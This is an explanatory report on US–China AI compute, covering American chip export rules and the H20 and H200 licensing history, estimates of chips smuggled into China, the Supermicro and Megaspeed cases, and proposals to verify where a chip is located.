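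National totals require more guesswork. If OpenAI still has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry, as Understanding AI reported, China also has around four million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic together would have twice that, before adding Google, Meta and other American companies. But OpenAI's compute has been growing fast, so the comparison may be out of date. The Chinese figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though the US would still be ahead.

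Planned spending also suggests that China is behind. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest a little over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies average about nine times that. Some of this money pays for buildings and power equipment, and the American companies also run many services unrelated to frontier models, so spending is only a rough guide to the stock of AI chips.

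China's compute is also spread among more developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, considers this a strength because dozens of capable companies can take turns leading, while the United States depends on three. Spreading compute this way makes China less vulnerable to one company's failure, but it is a disadvantage for training the largest models.

China is only several months behind in models, despite having far less compute. This may mean that compute matters less than supporters of chip restrictions think. But copying lets a follower stay fairly close with much less compute. The American companies also ordered many of their chips recently and have yet to finish a model with them.

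### Who uses AI more

Chinese companies do best in open-weight models. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Developers also build more new versions from Chinese models than from American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family, and Airbnb relies heavily on it for customer service.

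Downloads are a poor measure of total use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or download it fifty times for tests and never deploy it. Most leading American models are closed, so they do not appear in the count. Chan notes that American companies earn far more from their models than Chinese companies do.

Low prices were a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. In July the head of technology at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. By December the Chinese price advantage had shrunk. Huxiu gives an average cost of $5.08 per task for Z.ai's GLM-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis tests, five times the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which also scored 15 points higher. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many more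 tokens per task.

In industry, which country leads depends on the product. China leads in making humanoid robots. The Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 in 2025, though that is still very few for a country with China's manufacturing industry. Carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO are trying humanoid robots on their assembly lines, and China's existing suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors make it easier to increase production. But Chan regards the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving technology, and considers American software for controlling robots among the best.

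### One race or several

In the June 2026 Brookings podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Chan and R. David Edelman discussed why the two countries have chosen different strategies. Chan concludes that China is running "several different AI races", for cheap models, wide adoption and AI in physical products. China chose these partly because it lacks the chips and money to compete at the frontier. He says the United States would have a decisive advantage if the contest were only about compute and artificial general intelligence.

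On this view, a country could lack the best model and still gain more from AI than the country that has it. Most of a factory's benefit comes from fitting an adequate model to its machines and training its staff to use the model. A model six months more advanced may make little difference to that work.

Those who think the frontier is what counts reply that AI is improving too fast for a six-month delay to be minor. Scaling01 points out that the length of software task models can complete half the time has been doubling about every four months. If models can do a day's work now and the trend continues, they will be able to do 64 working days' worth in two years and more than 500 in three. A country six months behind would have models that could only do tasks about a third as long.

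The leader may also use its models to develop the next ones. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's model development tasks led by Claude, under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If better models substantially speed up research, a lead can grow by itself, and a country that concentrated on adoption might be unable to catch up later. However, a higher share of AI-led work does not prove that research is already moving faster, because it may still have to wait for people to make decisions.

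Even Chan told Congress that the United States must keep an edge in its best models, and that Chinese military and security agencies want AI for attack as well as defense. That edge can matter in hacking even without a race to artificial general intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Defenders who get a model with those abilities first can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one.

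## Which chips the United States lets China buy

The American control on AI chips has two parts. A formula scores chips by their specifications, and exporters need a license from BIS to send China any chip that scores high enough. A separate policy sets how BIS reviews the applications. Until January 2026, the policy was to refuse almost every application for a chip as strong as the H100. The Trump administration kept the formula but changed the policy, and by May BIS had approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips. Few of them seem to have reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing held them up.

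### How the score works

The rules call the score total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number in its calculations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations, which gives the same score. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

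The regulation counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step, then doubles the total. Nvidia's specifications already count them as two operations, so those speeds don't need to be doubled again when checking the figures. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the regulation ignores those higher speeds.

Since October 2023, exporting a data-center chip to China has required a license if the chip has a performance score of 4,800 or more. The H100 scores more than three times that. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers, performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores 2,368, less than half the threshold.

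BIS also divides the score by the chip's area in square millimeters and calls the result performance density. Without this second test, a manufacturer could sell small chips that each score below 4,800 and let the buyer combine them into something much stronger. A chip that scores only 1,600 falls under the same strict control as an H100 if its density is at least 5.92. Milder rules cover chips that score at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips can notify BIS in advance and wait for an answer.

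The H20's silicon measures 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9. The chip falls 32 points below the first of the milder limits and 0.3 below the second, so Nvidia evidently designed it to fit the regulation.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | License needed for China since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
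| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.35 | 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | its launch |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6.0 | its launch |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 | its launch |

The score leaves out memory speed. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, even though the H100's score is almost seven times as high.

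### Limits that Nvidia designed around

The first version of the rule, from October 7, 2022, required a license only for chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This left a gap, because a chip below either limit didn't need a license. The A100, then Nvidia's standard AI chip, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it narrowly met both limits and needed one.

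Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800. The H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the H100, and Chinese companies could legally buy it for about seven months in 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links and added the density test, which brought both chips under the export controls. Nvidia replaced them with the H20. This time the change hurt Chinese buyers severely, at least for training, because an H20 does arithmetic at only 15% of an H100's speed.

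When BIS sets a limit as a number, chip designers know how powerful their next product for China can be. BIS could instead write a vaguer rule and have officials judge each chip by its likely use, but then companies could not plan, and officials under pressure would have more room to give way. The United States soon both tightened and loosened its policy on the H20 without changing how chips are scored.

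### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip matching the H20's memory speed, link speed or combination of the two. This addressed the weakness in the score, since the H20's value came from its memory. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it could no longer sell and orders it had placed with suppliers.

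In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licenses after all. In August Trump said that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Within four months, the US government treated the H20 first as too dangerous to sell to China and then as a source of revenue, though neither the chip nor the evidence about what Chinese developers could do with it had changed.

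### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so unlike the H20, it is strong at both training models and serving users. Trump excluded Nvidia's newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. For chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, officials would now review applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's competing MI325X is less than 100 points below the first, which suggests that BIS set that limit to include it. The weakest of Nvidia's main Blackwell chips for data centers is far above both.

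According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), an exporter also has to show that the sale will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers. The Chinese buyer needs compliance procedures that include screening its own customers, and military use is still prohibited. An independent laboratory has to test the product in the United States to verify its "performance and security", in the words of a BIS press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

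The rule also limits a company's shipments of a given chip to China to at most half of what it sends to customers in the United States. This protects American buyers from shortages, but it is an odd way to protect a lead in AI, because the allowance grows with the chip's US sales regardless of how much compute China already has. A company also gets a separate allowance for each eligible chip.

BIS can check some conditions more easily than others. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed in an afternoon, but BIS has to rely largely on the buyer's reports to find out who is using the chip in China a year later.

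### The 25% payment

Trump wrote on social media that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America", according to ArcaMax. That sounds like a share of Nvidia's revenue, as with the H20, but a direct share has legal problems. The Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports, and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids charging a fee for a license application.

The administration got around this by taxing the chips when they enter the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the testing requirement means that chips bound for China must pass through the United States first. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that the government collects a 25% tariff on eligible chips at that point. The testing requirement therefore has a second purpose, because without it Nvidia could ship directly from Taiwan and there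 would be no import to tax.

A tariff applies to the value declared at customs, which may be lower than the price the Chinese buyer pays. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended October 25, 2026. If the declared value equals the sale price, the tariff on those chips is $600 million. That is too little to have much effect on the federal budget, so the revenue alone can't explain the policy.

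The payment doesn't limit what Chinese developers do with the chips. It makes the chips somewhat more expensive, but as the previous sections explained, Chinese companies have had more trouble finding chips than paying for them.

### Why the administration allowed the sales

Trump said the H200 decision would be good for American jobs, manufacturers and taxpayers and would keep national security strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". By then the H200 was about two years old, and Nvidia's American customers were buying Blackwell chips. Officials also hoped Chinese companies would stay dependent on American hardware rather than turn to Huawei.

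The decision was also part of a bargain. It followed trade negotiations, a meeting between Trump and Xi, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. If Beijing regards access to chips as part of a trade settlement, Washington may have to make concessions elsewhere to withdraw that access. The leverage Himes describes would then be harder to use than it was in 2022.

The H200 is old, but its value to China depends mostly on how it compares with the other chips Chinese developers can get. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), describes it as having capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match, particularly for training and in combination with Nvidia's software. A B200 scores 2.3 times as high as an H200, so American developers keep an advantage per chip, but Chinese developers can make up for some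 of the difference in speed by buying more H200s.

Mast told a hearing in January that if Nvidia could sell freely to the Chinese Communist Party, the party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". The new rule didn't allow free sales, though, and China still couldn't buy the newest chips. How much the rule strengthened China depended on how many licenses BIS granted, and the public didn't know that number for ten months.

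### What BIS approved

Federal law normally keeps export license applications confidential, but it lets Congress disclose them when secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used this power on November 19, 2026. Companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 of them from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

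EconoTimes lists these approvals by buyer, with subsidiaries here counted under their parent companies:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
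| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | none listed |

These add up to 572,000 chips, so other approvals account for about 308,000.

Seven of the approvals are for 75,000 chips each, though the buyers have very different needs. DiDi, which runs a taxi app, got approval for as many AMD chips as ByteDance, one of China's largest AI developers. BIS seems to have applied a standard maximum to each buyer's purchases from each supplier. If so, ByteDance and Tencent doubled their allowance by applying for chips from both Nvidia and AMD.

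Seventy-five thousand H200s are enough for a major training run. The run in the earlier example took 69 days on 10,000 H100s and would take a little over nine days on 75,000 H200s at the same efficiency. By the estimate cited earlier, DeepSeek will have fewer than 120,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

If all the approved chips were H200s and MI325Xs, they would have the combined arithmetic speed of roughly one million H100s. China's total compute is roughly estimated at four million H100-equivalents, so delivering all the approved chips would have increased it by about a quarter. Delivering everything the companies requested would have nearly doubled it.

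Opinions differ on whether BIS was strict. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one chip in four did not look careless. Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved licenses "with little scrutiny". The approval rate can't settle the question, because companies that expect a cut may ask for more than they need, and a uniform maximum would reduce the total without anyone examining the buyers closely.

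Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received so many and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. But the Defense Department added some of the companies to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, and being on it does not by itself bar a company from buying American chips. McGuire also said chips had been sent to China, but the records do not establish that they were.

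### How many chips arrived

BIS's tables, dated May 11, 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had received licenses but that deliveries were still negligible.

Nvidia shipped some chips after that. The $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter to October 25 comes to 80,000 to 96,000 chips if an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000. On November 17, Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

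A chip that Nvidia has sold may not have reached a Chinese data center. In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Beijing wants companies to rely more on Chinese chips. Several large internet companies had nonetheless obtained about 10,000 H200s each in the preceding months, and small quantities had arrived by indirect routes.

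The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the others. At the same prices, that many chips would cost $15 billion to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. BIS had also approved at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips by May, since at least 300,000 of the total were AMD's. Later licenses could explain part of the difference, and some of the stock may not have counted as sold. The two sources may also have overestimated the number. The figure of 10,000 chips per company is more plausible, because it fits the modest sales and the reports of Beijing's reluctance.

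Prices also suggest that few H200s reached China. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Several hundred thousand chips arriving would probably have pushed the price down.

The evidence suggests that tens of thousands of licensed H200s had reached mainland China by November, perhaps a tenth of the number approved or less. When Himes spoke in October of slowing the flow of chips, Beijing was slowing the flow of licensed H200s more than Washington was. That could change quickly. If the reported stock in Hong Kong exists and was exported under valid licenses, Beijing can probably let it in without a new US decision, because US export rules already treat Hong Kong as part of China. Six hundred thousand H200s would add about 15% to China's estimated stock of compute.

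Chinese companies can also buy weaker chips in large numbers, because the limits apply to the strength of each chip and not to how many a buyer orders. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If each card scores just under 4,800, three million of them have the arithmetic speed of about 900,000 H100s, nearly as much as all the chips BIS approved. Graphics cards usually have slower memory and poorer links than chips like the H200, which makes them much less useful for training large models. They can still run models for users, which would free better chips for research.

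### New Matrix

The licenses depend on BIS knowing who will handle the chips. In November 2026 the New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS had approved to build H200s into servers. According to 彭's (2026) account of the investigation, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, the reporters found an empty building in an industrial park northwest of Beijing, with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

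BIS had allowed New Matrix to receive some of the most sought-after chips in China, though the company was about 17 months old and had left almost no trace online of any business there. Corporate records linked its owners to Wise Road, a private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund. No government has confirmed this, and a young company can have a registered address where nobody works.

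The newspaper had reported in September on a second approved company, Maginfra. Maginfra shared patents and staff with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026). By September, about two dozen companies had received licenses.

Both companies build servers, which makes the problem worse. Chips usually pass through a server builder before they reach the customer that will run them, so even if Alibaba is the buyer it appears to be, the builder can send some of Alibaba's chips elsewhere. Mast called New Matrix and Maginfra fake companies and suspected "smuggling fronts". Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, according to his committee.

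Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the license terms. In response to the committee's disclosures, Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and the approvals came with strict conditions. BIS said several government agencies take part in its decisions. Neither explained in its response how a company with an empty office passed the review.

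## Smuggled chips

Chinese companies have also bought American AI chips from smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives the most detailed public estimate, estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of China's compute at the time and about 3% of the world's. It was also three times the computing power of all the H20s that China had legally imported before the April 2025 ban.

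The estimate is very uncertain, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal purchases and domestic production, so smuggled chips made up between a fifth and more than half of the total.

### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on diversions from legitimate supply chains outside China and the other on sales to users inside it. American prosecutors and journalists uncover some of the diversions. The dealers in China are easier to find, because selling restricted chips is legal there and they want customers.

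For the diversions, Epoch AI listed the cases alleged in 2024 and 2025. The smallest is a college student with six A100s, and the largest involves about 80,000 chips in servers made by the American company Supermicro. Together they come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

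smuggled compute ≈ alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the chips in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Taking the middle of each range gives about 192,000 H100-equivalents, including the smaller cases. If 80% of the reporting is accurate and a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, a rough total is 192,000 × 0.8 / 0.25, or about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation, which draws random values for every uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000.

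Epoch AI estimated the sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and a wider range for the number of dealers in 2025, when journalists published less about them. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The resulting median is 700,000.

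Epoch AI averaged the random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversions. The result has a narrower range than either simulation alone, which is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. But both simulations rely partly on the same newspaper investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### The weakest assumptions

The total depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI based its middle value of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the rough calculation above, a detection rate of 10% gives a total of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI gives its range as 10 to 80% in its main text but 10 to 60% in a note.

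Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of the alleged compute. Dividing by 25% therefore implies that there are several more schemes of that size that nobody has found. If large schemes are easier to detect than small ones, which seems likely, the total is too high.

Neither of the two cases has gone to trial. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China, about a fifth of the total in the case. Counting only those servers and leaving out Megaspeed reduces the alleged compute from 282,000 to about 60,000 H100-equivalents. The total smuggled is still likely in the hundreds of thousands, given how many dealers journalists found. But the estimate that smuggled chips provide a third of China's compute is only the middle of a wide range.

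### Other estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, thought smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow. For a 2025 CNAS working paper, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended their estimate to cover 2025.

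| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | 2024 and 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sales in China | 2024 and 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
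| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI modeled its calculation of Chinese sales on theirs.

Customs records are a more independent check on the smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips. But the gap is about the size one would expect if the estimates are right.

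Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Dealers began to offer Blackwell chips, which are much more powerful, and the temporary ban on the H20 gave Chinese companies another reason to buy illegally. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips were smuggled into China over about three months during that ban. Smuggling can therefore offset part of the effect of a tighter rule.

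Smuggling probably does not cancel the whole effect of the restrictions. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price, and they often come in small lots. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies had bought 15% of that stock in a free market, they would have had 3.3 million. Smuggling supplied a fifth of that amount, or almost half at the top of Epoch AI's range. The 15% is only an illustration, but on any similar assumption the restrictions still reduced China's supply considerably.

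### The Supermicro case

American prosecutors have described a similar pattern in several cases. A company that looks legitimate buys servers and claims to be the end user, the business that will run them. The servers go to a country where the buyer needs no license or faces fewer questions, and then on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds references to transit points in Southeast Asia and relabeled goods in the records of such prosecutions.

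In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), the servers contained H200 and B200 chips. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the company's general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a fixer.

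Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming the company as the end user, Fox News reported.

Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the case in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, and the company said it had cooperated with investigators, according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters.

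Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

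Sun's plea came just over five months after Epoch AI published its estimate. The plea makes the largest item on Epoch AI's list more credible, but it does not establish how many chips reached China, because a defendant can admit to a conspiracy without anyone proving the full quantity.

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Most of the other cases on Epoch AI's list are far smaller. One involves 1,776 H100s and another 400 A100s.

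### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. It began in 2015 as the Singapore branch of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and took its current name in March 2023. That November it became an official Nvidia cloud partner, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

Megaspeed grew very quickly. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, and that Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

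The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on a gap between Megaspeed's imports and the equipment found at its sites. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the sites. American officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware.

The 50,000 missing processors may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI therefore allowed for anything from none to all of them having reached China. Megaspeed could also legally serve Chinese customers by renting them chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for such computing capacity, according to a person who spoke to Reuters.

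The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

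The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). More than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS had not added the company to the Entity List.

That changed after the scandal over Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly cost him his job. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies that she is a spy, and Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage.

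The day after Jensen Huang resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he said, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and said he was being careful not to upset China.

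BIS finally listed Megaspeed on November 23, 2026, along with Apex, Megaspeed's parent company Swiftdata, and four of its subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will normally refuse licenses for exports to them. It cited the risk of diversion but did not state that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open, so it had evidently not prevented BIS from acting earlier.

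The listing may have little effect on Nvidia's direct sales, which the company said it would stop in June 2025. It matters more for other suppliers and for spare parts. McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 licenses, questioned whether it would block any AI chips, because BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such listings to goods made abroad. BIS replied that its existing rules cover advanced chips made outside the United States.

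Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. The accounts published in November report no criminal charges against Megaspeed.

### What enforcement lacks

BIS is a small agency for this work. In fiscal 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million to enforce controls on thousands of products worldwide. It has only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even when an officer inspects a site, the chips can be moved afterward.

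BIS often doesn't know where to look for smuggled chips. Until November 2026, companies could generally ship AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a license if neither the buyer nor its parent company was Chinese, so BIS had no applications to review. In the Megaspeed case, it had to ask Nvidia who had bought what. Commerce now requires licenses for many shipments to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. That will give BIS better records of sales, but also more applications to check.

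ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a know-your-customer scheme, like the checks banks make on their clients. Sellers and cloud companies would have to find out who really controls a buyer and report it. This might expose a new company with no plausible need for thousands of chips. It would do less against an established company that lies about where its chips are.

BIS also depends on foreign governments, because its agents cannot simply enter a warehouse in another country. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to use it to get around American controls. But in November Singapore complained that the United States had given only "limited" help with Singapore's investigation, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department.

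### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a company or regulator check a chip's position without visiting it. In one version, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random question over the internet. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

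greatest possible distance = round-trip time × signal speed / 2

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. Passing the question through another machine in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because the signed answer still has to come from the chip.

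A slow response proves much less, because the network may be congested. The method can confirm that a chip is near its declared site, but it cannot find a missing one. It would still have been useful in Megaspeed's case, because Nvidia or BIS could have tested all 136,000 processors within days and asked the company to explain those that did not respond.

Nvidia has objected to building government controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that secret access or a remote off switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. Chinese regulators had shown such distrust days earlier, when they summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

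Supporters of location checks reply that a chip can respond to a timed request without letting anyone read its data or switch it off. That answers most of Reber's objection, although any added software can contain flaws, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its responses.

Nvidia had developed optional location software by December 2025, which suggests that the technical obstacles are manageable. But a smuggler has no reason to install optional software and can keep chips off the internet. To catch smugglers, the United States would have to require location checks, as the proposed Chip Security Act aims to do, and BIS would need enough staff to investigate chips that stop reporting their location.

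## Chips rented in other countries

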